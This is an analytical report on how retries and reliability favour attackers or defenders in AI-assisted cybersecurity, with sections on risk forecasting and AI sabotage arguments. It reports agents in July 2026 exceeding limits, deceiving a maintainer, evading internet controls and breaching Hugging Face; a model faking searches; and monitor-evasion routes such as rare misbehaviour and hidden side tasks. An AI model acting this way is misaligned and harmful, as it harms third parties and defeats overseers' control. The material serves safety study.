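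Other flaws cause no crash. A logic bug breaks an unwritten rule about how software should behave. For example, a shop's website might show one customer another's orders while appearing to run normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Ticong's *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* (2026) reports that a search of 25 projects found protections that had been off without anyone noticing. Extra attempts help less with such flaws until someone writes the broken rule in a form that a program can test.

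The largest public record of false reports comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic has given selected organisations early access to its Mythos models since April 2026 to find flaws in important software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for open-source software, as of 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that Claude produced | 37,966 |
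| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, so about one in 17 was false. But they had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and the rate may not hold for the other 31,590. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, the confirmed findings include duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Of the reports sent to maintainers, 3,225 came directly from Anthropic, which warns that some may be false.

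The results at curl, the data-transfer tool, were far worse. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had received 45 reports and analysed 34. Of those, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine were still awaiting a decision, so 76% of the 25 decided reports were wrong. This may be partly because people have examined curl's code unusually closely. When few flaws are left to find, a high share of the reports that pass even a careful check will be false.

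*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, harshly criticizes Glasswing's results. It counts only 217 fixes, and it doubts the 94.2% because Anthropic has marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419. *Glasswing* (2026), by KIberblick, a German site that runs its own AI bug search, points out that the 217 are only the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's register, while maintainers have released patches for 629. The 629 is the better measure of how many flaws have been closed. Duplicates don't count against the model's accuracy either, because a flaw that someone else found first is still real.

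VulnCheck's complaint about severity is stronger. Maintainers who can't trust the severity ratings have to read every finding, and according to KIberblick, VulnCheck cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

Glasswing's total is much larger than the dashboard's. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws. Outsiders can't check most of them, because companies often fix their own products without announcing it.

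### Proofs that cover every input

Fuzzing is a best-of-k search, so running a million inputs without a crash doesn't show that no input causes one. There are more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes, and an attacker will deliberately look for the ones that cause a crash. A mathematical proof can cover every possible input.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source libraries, produced with the company Theorem. The researchers turned existing fuzz tests into precise claims that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof system checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs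 for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the work took a few weeks and covered 239 starting points in the libraries' code.

Before AI, proofs on this scale took far too much work to be practical. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the new proofs at about 180 million lines. Machine-written proofs can be very wordy, which hardly matters because no human has to read them, but it means that line counts don't measure the two projects' relative difficulty.

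As in mathematics, retries are safe because the proof checker rejects invalid proofs. For this reason, *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) calls writing proofs one of the best uses of language models.

A proof's usefulness depends on the claim it proves, and these claims concern single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V chip, running under a model of the Linux operating system with a fixed amount of memory. They would not rule out a logic bug that leaks private data without causing a crash. RISC-V chips are also much less common than x86 chips, which most servers use, although the restriction to RISC-V may not last. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof covering everything one x86 program does under Linux, from start to finish, but that is far short of covering 123 libraries.

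Failed attempts at a proof are harder to interpret, because the claim may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the model to prove. Some failures reveal a bug, and OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Anthropic is also publishing claims it could not prove, which lets others try to settle them.

### A thousand false alarms for ten attacks

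Live intrusion detection is poorly suited to retries, mainly because attacks are rare. Suppose a company's monitoring system examines a million events a day, ten of which are attacks, and that it catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary events. It will catch 9.9 attacks a day on average and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to investigate, the false ones alone take 167 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 20 people.

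The defender could run ten independent checks on each event and raise an alarm if any of them flags it. This best-of-ten rule makes the alarm system much worse, because it catches one extra attack every ten days but adds about 9,000 false alarms every day.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Attacks caught, out of 10 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A single check flags the event | 9.9 | 1,000 |
| Any of ten checks flags it | 10.0 | 9,955 |
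| At least two of ten flag it | 10.0 | 45 |
| All ten flag it | 9.0 | 0 |

Requiring two checks to agree is less effective at reducing false alarms than it looks, because ten runs of one model, like repeated verdicts from one judge, will often share the same mistake. An administrator who logs in at three in the morning to repair a server may look suspicious to all ten. If a tenth of each check's false alarms come from events like that, about 100 false alarms a day will remain even if the company requires all ten to agree.

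Defenders can also benefit from repetition because, as Bejtlich argued, they need to notice only one sign of an intrusion. If an attack leaves 20 traces and a strict check catches each with an independent probability of 20%, the chance of catching at least one is 98.8%. A company can therefore use a stricter check with fewer false alarms and still catch most long attacks, though on average it won't detect them until the fifth trace. The strict check will usually miss an attack that takes only two or three steps.

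Real detection rates can also be far below 99%. In AISI's test on its own platform, a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take over login credentials.

Automatic blocking produces the same false alarms, but each one does damage before anyone can review it. In the example, the single check would block about 1,000 ordinary events a day to stop ten attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, advises organisations to start AI agents on lower-risk uses, keep human approval for high-impact actions and make sure they can reverse what an agent does. Reversibility matters because a false alarm that makes a customer log in again is a nuisance, but one that shuts down a hospital's network could be a disaster.

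Patches have a similar problem. A company can test each one on a copy, but the live system may differ from the copy in ways that matter. If the company installs 100 patches and each has an independent 1% chance of breaking something, the chance of at least one breakage is 63%, so it needs a high all-of-k rate. Rushing makes a breakage more likely, but delay leaves flaws open to attack.

### What extra spending buys each side

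If retries and longer attempts favour attackers, spending more money should improve a model's attacks more than its defence. Kassianik and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by comparing the hacking challenges in Cybench with a defensive test called BOTS v1. In BOTS v1, agents search stored logs to answer 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware attack at a fictional company. For each model, they compared the full score with the score when every run costing more than $0.80 was counted as a failure.

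| Model | Hacking, $0.80 limit | Hacking, full budget | Investigation, $0.80 limit | Investigation, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.4% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Two of these models gained much more on hacking, while GPT-5.5 gained more on investigation. This is partly because some scores had little room to rise. With the smaller budget, Opus was already above 90% on investigation, and GPT-5.5 was above 90% on hacking.

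DeepSeek is the most useful case because it had plenty of room to improve on both tests. When the researchers repeated the investigation with the spending limit doubled from $2.10 to $4.20, its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the range of chance. Opus scored far higher with 603 tool calls than DeepSeek did with 4,450 at the lower limit. Kassianik and colleagues think that extra money often pays for more searches after an agent has missed the important clue. An agent investigating logs has no equivalent of the hidden flag that a hacker can use to confirm the job is done.

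This study is decent evidence about one kind of defensive work, but it doesn't support a general claim about attack and defence. The test used a single old, public set of logs, and some models may have seen the answers in training. Given only the questions, without tools or logs, GPT-5.5 scored 54.9% and Opus 50.0%. The study measured longer attempts, so it doesn't show what several fresh attempts would add. Searching one's own code is also defensive, but it has more in common with the hacking test.

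### Finding the flaw the attacker will use

Even where retries work well for defenders, a defender has to find and fix the particular flaw the attacker will use, while the attacker can use any serious flaw. In Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian, the defender's position is therefore almost hopeless, because every bug is equally hard to find and the two men rarely find the same one.

Real flaws vary in how hard they are to find, which helps the defender. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that a model finds in 5% of runs and another 900 that it finds in 0.01% of runs. A defender who makes 100 runs will find only about 108 of the 1,000. An attacker who makes ten runs of the same model on the original program will find about 41, and the defender will already have found all but about one of those. Glasswing's duplicates rose from two to 1,670 between early September and early November, which suggests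 that such overlap is common. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

However, the attacker needs only one flaw. Even if the defender has fixed everything it found, the attacker has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one open flaw in those ten runs. Raising the defender's runs from 100 to 1,000 lowers that chance only to 56%, because the remaining flaws are hard to find. But if the defender has fixed only half of what it found, the attacker can expect to find about 21 open flaws. This defender would gain much more from faster repairs than from more searching.

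Repairs are usually slow. By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the 5,087 findings they had received through Anthropic's open-source programme. They will eventually fix a higher share of the real flaws, because some reports were recent and others were false. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic said that finding flaws had become vastly easier and that the bottleneck was people's capacity to assess, report and patch them. Mozilla made its 423 fixes in a month, but more than 100 people contributed code, and many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. In late October, curl stopped taking private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws and asked people to post them publicly, citing an "avalanche" of reports.

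A patch protects only the people who install it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after the fix to protect users who are slow to update. Moody's, the credit-rating company, found that organisations typically take three months to patch flaws that attackers are already exploiting, according to an October headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

Defenders have some advantages over attackers. A company can search its own source code, which an outsider attacking a commercial product usually can't see, though open-source software gives both sides the same view. It can also reset a copy of its network as often as it likes, and no one will lock it out after a failed attempt. Defenders can learn from failed attempts too. In the logs from its search, Mozilla saw many attempts to escape one of Firefox's protective barriers by a route that an earlier redesign had closed.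 Those failures, which might have gone unrecorded if a real attacker had made them, were good evidence that the redesign worked.

Defenders can also get the best models first. About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview in early April (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). According to Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI*, Anthropic had set up three levels of access for defenders by October, and vetted teams could use models with fewer safeguards. Other users may get very little help. Claude Fable 5, a publicly available version, refused all 117 of its runs in the hacking test by Kassianik and colleagues.

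This head start lasts only until attackers get a model of similar ability, perhaps by downloading one. A defender who spends six months finding flaws but fixes few of them will have gained little by then, since the attackers' model is likely to find many of the same flaws. A proof that software has no flaws of a certain kind offers longer protection, because it still rules out those flaws when attackers get better models.

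## Harm from a system acting on its own

If an AI system does something harmful once in a million requests, ten million requests will produce about ten harmful acts, without anyone trying to cause one. An attacker has to pay for failed attempts and recognise the successful one. Neither limit applies when a system causes harm during ordinary use, because users pay for the requests to get useful work done, and the harm happens whether or not anyone recognises it. The amount of harm depends on how often the behaviour occurs, how many requests the system receives and how soon somebody steps in.

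### Rates and volume

The average number of occurrences is the rate multiplied by the number of requests. The chance of at least one occurrence follows the best-of-k formula, with requests in place of attempts. At a rate of one in a million, that chance is 9.5% in 100,000 requests, 63% in a million and over 99.99% in ten million.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that receives a million queries a day and produces a harmful output for one in a million of them. A footnote treats the average of one harmful output a day as if it were the probability of at least one, which is 63%. The difference hardly matters in practice, because the probability of at least one over a week is 99.9%.

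They also point out that people send language models billions of queries a day, far more than any test can cover. By the rule of three, a developer who runs three million tests without an incident can say with 95% confidence only that the incident rate is below one in a million. At a billion requests a day, there could still be almost 1,000 incidents daily.

An average rate, like an average benchmark score, can hide a wide spread. It is useful to know how risky the worst requests are, because if all the harm comes from one request in a million, a developer could remove the danger by finding that kind of request.

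### Forecasting the riskiest request

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, mostly from Anthropic, tried to predict rare behaviours from small tests. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour in question. The riskiest of 100,000 requests will usually have a higher elicitation probability than the riskiest of 1,000, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village.

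The researchers could measure extremely small probabilities because they mostly looked for one particular sentence in the output. Multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in that sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, so they could detect a one-in-a-billion chance without generating a billion answers.

To extrapolate, they convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share of requests above a given score often falls exponentially at the top end. The logarithm of that share is then a straight line, aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score to expect from the riskiest of n requests:

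ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Each tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same amount to the score, which multiplies log p by the same fraction. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 10^−8 chance of causing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−4 chance. The exponent has halved, and under this method it should halve again with each further tenfold increase, giving a 1% chance for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and a 10% chance for the riskiest of 100,000. A developer who sent 1,000 requests and read one answer to each would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

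Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores in each test. Most of their data came from asking older Claude models for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all the sizes tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of those misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average error was under two percentage points. Underestimating is the worse error in a safety forecast, and these forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve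 to all the scores.

Jones and colleagues also tested behaviour closer to autonomy risk. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and varied the standing instructions that told the model what job it was doing. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Forecasts are most needed when no instructions in the small test made the bad answer more likely than not, and in those cases the errors were 14 and 18 points respectively. The researchers acknowledge that a model with real tools may act differently from how it answers a quiz.

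Their method assumes that future requests will resemble the tested ones, and they checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of requests. Going from a thousand test requests to a billion real ones means extrapolating over a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than the largest they checked.

### Forecasts since 2025

In later work, Angell and colleagues measure rare behaviour with fewer samples by altering a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then correcting for the change. Suppose the altered model answers harmfully in 10% of tries and is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write each of those answers. In 500 tries it gives about 50 harmful answers. Each counts as a thousandth of an answer, so the estimated rate for the original model is 0.05 in 500, or one in 10,000. The method matched estimates from direct sampling with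 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, so most outsiders cannot use it on commercial systems. They also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so a careful estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs only the model's answers. They find the most extreme answers in a first batch, search for more extreme ones near the prompts that produced them, and repeat. If each of three rounds keeps the top tenth, the final group represents one prompt in 1,000. They used as few as 200 queries to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce runaway long answers. However, their prompts come from an artificial distribution of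 tokens, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers had an unreleased model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations and counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

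The sizes were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of that error to differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers could reduce.

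The simulation is also likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only a 9.5% chance of including it, while a hundred million real conversations would produce about ten such catastrophes. Long agent tasks are even harder to simulate because each step depends on files, websites and other programs. Both of the serious incidents of July 2026 happened during such tasks.

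### Two incidents in July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceived people to win approval for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

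AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out dangerous hacking requests. It had also deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents did not escape from a sealed environment. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a set-up error made the exercise appear unsolvable by legitimate means, but other agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed.

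Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. This implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These percentages cannot be applied to public use, where the filters are on. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

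The incident at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, did more damage. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in its internal hacking tests got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, apparently because they expected to find material there to help them pass the tests. They gained administrator-level access and took private code and some private data.

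OpenAI ran the tests without its production classifiers, its usual standing instructions or the automatic review it applies to released products. It says those safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. A research model never intended for release carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, and that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a route. Redwood Research, which took part in an independent review, says that OpenAI's redactions removed important information and that the review's scope did not include checking OpenAI's report.

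Nobody at either organisation wanted a break-in, but the agents had much of what makes retries useful to an attacker. They had a goal, could tell when they were making progress and could keep trying. OpenAI had trained its research model for persistence and for working with other agents, and its agents also left notes for one another, so later runs built on what earlier runs had found. A low chance of success per action is little reassurance when the system keeps retrying on its own.

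### One bad run or a thousand good ones

Some harms are serious even if they happen only once. If an agent deletes a hospital's only copy of its records, its good behavior in the previous million runs does not undo the damage. For such harms, the relevant figure is the chance of at least one occurrence, and an erratic system is more dangerous than a steady one.

Other harms require a long series of undetected successes. A system would have to distort many results to mislead its developer's safety research for a year. If each act has a probability d of being exposed, and a single exposure would lead people to stop the system, the chance of completing m acts is (1 − d)^m. This is an all-of-k rate, so unreliability makes the harm less likely.

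| Chance of exposure per act | 10 acts needed | 100 acts needed | 1,000 acts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The protection depends on people responding to what they see. If they dismiss the first exposure as a harmless fault, the system can keep trying, and the table greatly understates its chance of success.

### Mistakes as reassurance

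Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the argument about long series. The report defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible".

Part of the case rests on mistakes Opus 4.6 made in testing, where it sometimes got dates wrong, ignored tools it had and deleted files by accident. Anthropic treats these mistakes as indirect evidence that the model is not reliable enough to hide a goal across many tests and large numbers of monitored conversations. It adds that a handful of clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it much more closely. To succeed, the model would have to avoid easily detected errors, keep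 its plans out of its written reasoning and judge correctly when someone was watching.

When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden task while appearing to work only on another, it succeeded 18% of the time with its reasoning visible to a monitor. At that rate, it would complete five such tasks in a row about once in 5,000 tries. But if failures had no consequences, it would succeed at least once in ten tries 86% of the time, so the 18% rate is reassuring only if people catch the failures and act on them.

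Anthropic rates eight routes to catastrophe by how often the model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest act would be. It also judges how much monitoring reduces each risk.

| Route | Frequency needed | Difficulty | Help from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately poor work on safety research | High | Low | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate |
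| Hidden weaknesses in code for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate |
| Corrupting later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying itself to outside computers | Low | High | Moderate |
| Running an unmonitored copy inside the company | Moderate | High | Weak |
| Sabotage inside other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate |
| Distorting government decisions | High | Moderate | Weak |

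Unreliability reduces risk most on the routes that require difficult acts or many acts. It can increase risk in the first row, because a model that often writes faulty code by accident could hide deliberate faults among the accidental ones. For that route, Anthropic relies mainly on its finding that the model has no inclination to do this. Anthropic also says that even one successful launch of an unmonitored copy inside the company could have serious consequences.

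A capable model could also try to evade tests by misbehaving very rarely. If it misbehaved in an average of one run in 100,000, it would have a 99% chance of passing 1,000 tests but would almost certainly misbehave at least once in a million real runs. Anthropic tested this ability but has no confidence in the result, because it thinks the test failed to draw out what the model could do.

### What METR accepts and what it doubts

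METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the overall risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but is less convinced by the reasoning. The argument from everyday mistakes appears in support of the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marks its view of that claim as "uncertain" and says the evidence does not strongly support it. It points to misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and it thinks the model may have recognised many of the tests as artificial. A model that makes mistakes with dates may still be able to do that.

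METR also objects that Anthropic offers little evidence of what the model cannot do on its own. The main evidence is a survey in which none of 16 staff thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace a junior researcher within three months. METR doubts that such a survey would reliably catch new abilities. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* goes further and finds inadequate support for the related conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

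METR would have been less confident that the risk of sabotage was low if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is useful evidence against frequent, visible harm but weaker evidence against rare or hidden behaviour, and it is available only after release.

The argument from unreliability also assumes that visible failures lead to effective correction, but they did not at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. In May, agents began leaving each other notes and reaching the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to the hacking tests, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop them. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents were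 getting out again by another route. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

These agents left plenty of evidence and still had weeks to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that, according to OpenAI's investigation, training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. If so, each repetition made later success more likely. The case does not show that Anthropic would respond as slowly, but it is a good reason to ask developers how often their monitors raise warnings and how often past warnings led them to stop a system. AISI responded faster, containing its incident within about an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

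The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's next assessment raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Reassurance that depends on models making mistakes will weaken as they make fewer, possibly quickly. If the chance of exposure per act falls from 1% to 0.1%, the chance of completing 1,000 acts unnoticed rises from 0.004% to 37%.

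## What unreliability at ordinary work shows about misuse

Anthropic's argument from everyday mistakes was about a system acting on its own. A similar argument applies to misuse. If a company can't trust an agent to change a hotel booking, the agent is unlikely to be much use to a criminal.

Few people state the inference that bluntly. The closest versions came after Anthropic's report on the 2025 espionage campaign in which Claude Code attacked about 30 organisations. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some independent researchers thought current agents incapable of such attacks. It adds that a few successes among dozens of targets undercut Anthropic's claim of newly dangerous abilities. Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, argues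 that agents speed up human attackers but are far from autonomous weapons. (Paganini mistakes the campaign for a simulation, but the argument doesn't depend on this.) Both pieces argue from what agents can't do in hacking, not from how they perform in office work, so neither quite makes the inference.

A low success rate is not very reassuring when attackers can make many attempts. If an agent breaches 10% of its targets, a group that attacks 30 can expect three breaches and has a 96% chance of at least one. A spy agency might be satisfied with that result. A tool that speeds up a human attacker also makes a low success rate matter less, because the attacker can make more attempts.

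### The case for the inference

The argument from office work to hacking is still a serious one, because the two draw on many of the same skills. In both, an agent has to follow a long plan, read the output of its tools correctly and notice when something has gone wrong. Models have also improved at similar rates on hacking and software tasks. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from METR's results.

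Criminals also have limited time. Suppose a task would take an expert seven hours and an agent succeeds at it 1% of the time. If the attacker needs ten minutes to check each try, a success takes nearly 17 hours of checking on average, so an expert would finish sooner without the agent. *On economics of ASI agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about when a dangerous autonomous agent could cover its own costs, likewise treats the cost of verification as the limiting factor under one model of how agents fail.

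Many of the worst plots also allow only a few tries. Someone trying to steal one ministry's files may be shut out after the first failure, and a novice in a laboratory may need a week for each attempt. An agent that usually fails is a poor tool for these people, just as it is for a business.

### How unreliable are current agents?

The most thorough evidence comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The first version, from February, covered 14 models. The final version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 customer-service tasks from *τ-bench*, after removing 24 that contained errors. They ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail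 at random.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the customer-service tasks and barely any on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways of approaching a task.

An agent's outcome consistency on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of its runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and so does one that succeeds in one run out of five. An agent that always fails gets a perfect 1. Rabanser and colleagues designed the score this way to separate reliability from ability, so we can't judge from it alone what an attacker could achieve.

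The overall reliability score averages consistency, resistance to faults and rewording, and how well the agent predicts its own failures. A business needs all of these. An attacker who can retry freely loses little from inconsistency, and one with a good verifier doesn't need the agent to know when it has failed. A low score therefore matters much more to the business than to the attacker.

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study. But in a submission to the US government, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call unreliable behaviour a security vulnerability even when nobody is attacking. One of their examples is an airline's agent that approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts. Such unreliability at ordinary work can make fraud possible.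 If the refund is one the airline should refuse, a cheat who asks five times has a 99% chance of getting it, assuming the answers are independent.

An agent that works unattended needs to be more reliable than an assistant whose output a person reviews. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because somebody checks the code. When people call an agent too unreliable for real work, they usually mean it is too unreliable to run unattended. A criminal who reads each result and discards the bad ones is using the agent as an assistant, so it doesn't need to be very reliable.

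### Do newer models change this?

The final version of the study includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and its conclusion did not change. Princeton University's *Agent*, a results page for GPT-5.5, lists an accuracy of 62.8% and an overall reliability score of 0.79 on one benchmark, and 79.5% and 0.89 on the other.

On some coding work the gap has almost closed. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 on 21 tasks involving Rails, a toolkit for building websites. The model succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and completed 20 of the tasks at least once. If each task had three runs, its best-of-three rate was 95%, and it must have completed 18 or 19 tasks every time, an all-of-three rate of at least 86%.

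AI models are still far from reliable at office work. Toloka's *Fable 5 reset the leaderboard. The blind spots didn't move* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 57.8% of a set of business tasks in all five runs, the highest share among 28 models. The GPT-5.5 family completed 46% to 48%. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but its figures are in line with those in the study by Li and colleagues, where Claude Opus 5 completed 47.53% of office tasks on all twenty attempts.

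In *New Paper*, their blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think high-stakes work without supervision needs success rates of 99.9% to 99.999%. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach those rates, because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be as hard as the last. They acknowledge that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the current trend continued in a straight line.

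### Time horizons for a business and an attacker

Time horizons show how much the length of tasks an agent can usefully attempt can differ between ordinary work and misuse. A time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. METR usually reports the 50% horizon because it is the easiest to estimate. A business may care more about the 99% horizon, while an attacker with a hundred tries may care about the 1% horizon. A hundred independent tries with a 1% success rate give a 63% chance of at least one success.

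Converting one horizon into another requires an assumption about how success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed the simplest, a constant risk of failure for each minute of human work. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, compares it to radioactive decay. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/T), because every additional T of work halves it. Setting that chance equal to p gives

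horizon at success rate p = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, the 99% horizon is about 52 seconds and the 1% horizon about 6.6 hours.

Hamilton (2026) tested this assumption on METR's data using the Weibull distribution, which engineers use for parts whose risk of failure changes with age. It has a shape parameter, κ. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(t/T)^κ), and the horizon becomes

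T × [ln(p) / ln(0.5)]^(1/κ).

When κ is 1, this is Ord's formula. When κ is below 1, an agent's risk of failing at any moment falls the longer it has worked without failing. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and put the typical value for AI agents at about 0.6. With that value, the same one-hour agent has a 99% horizon of about 3 seconds and a 1% horizon of about 23 hours.

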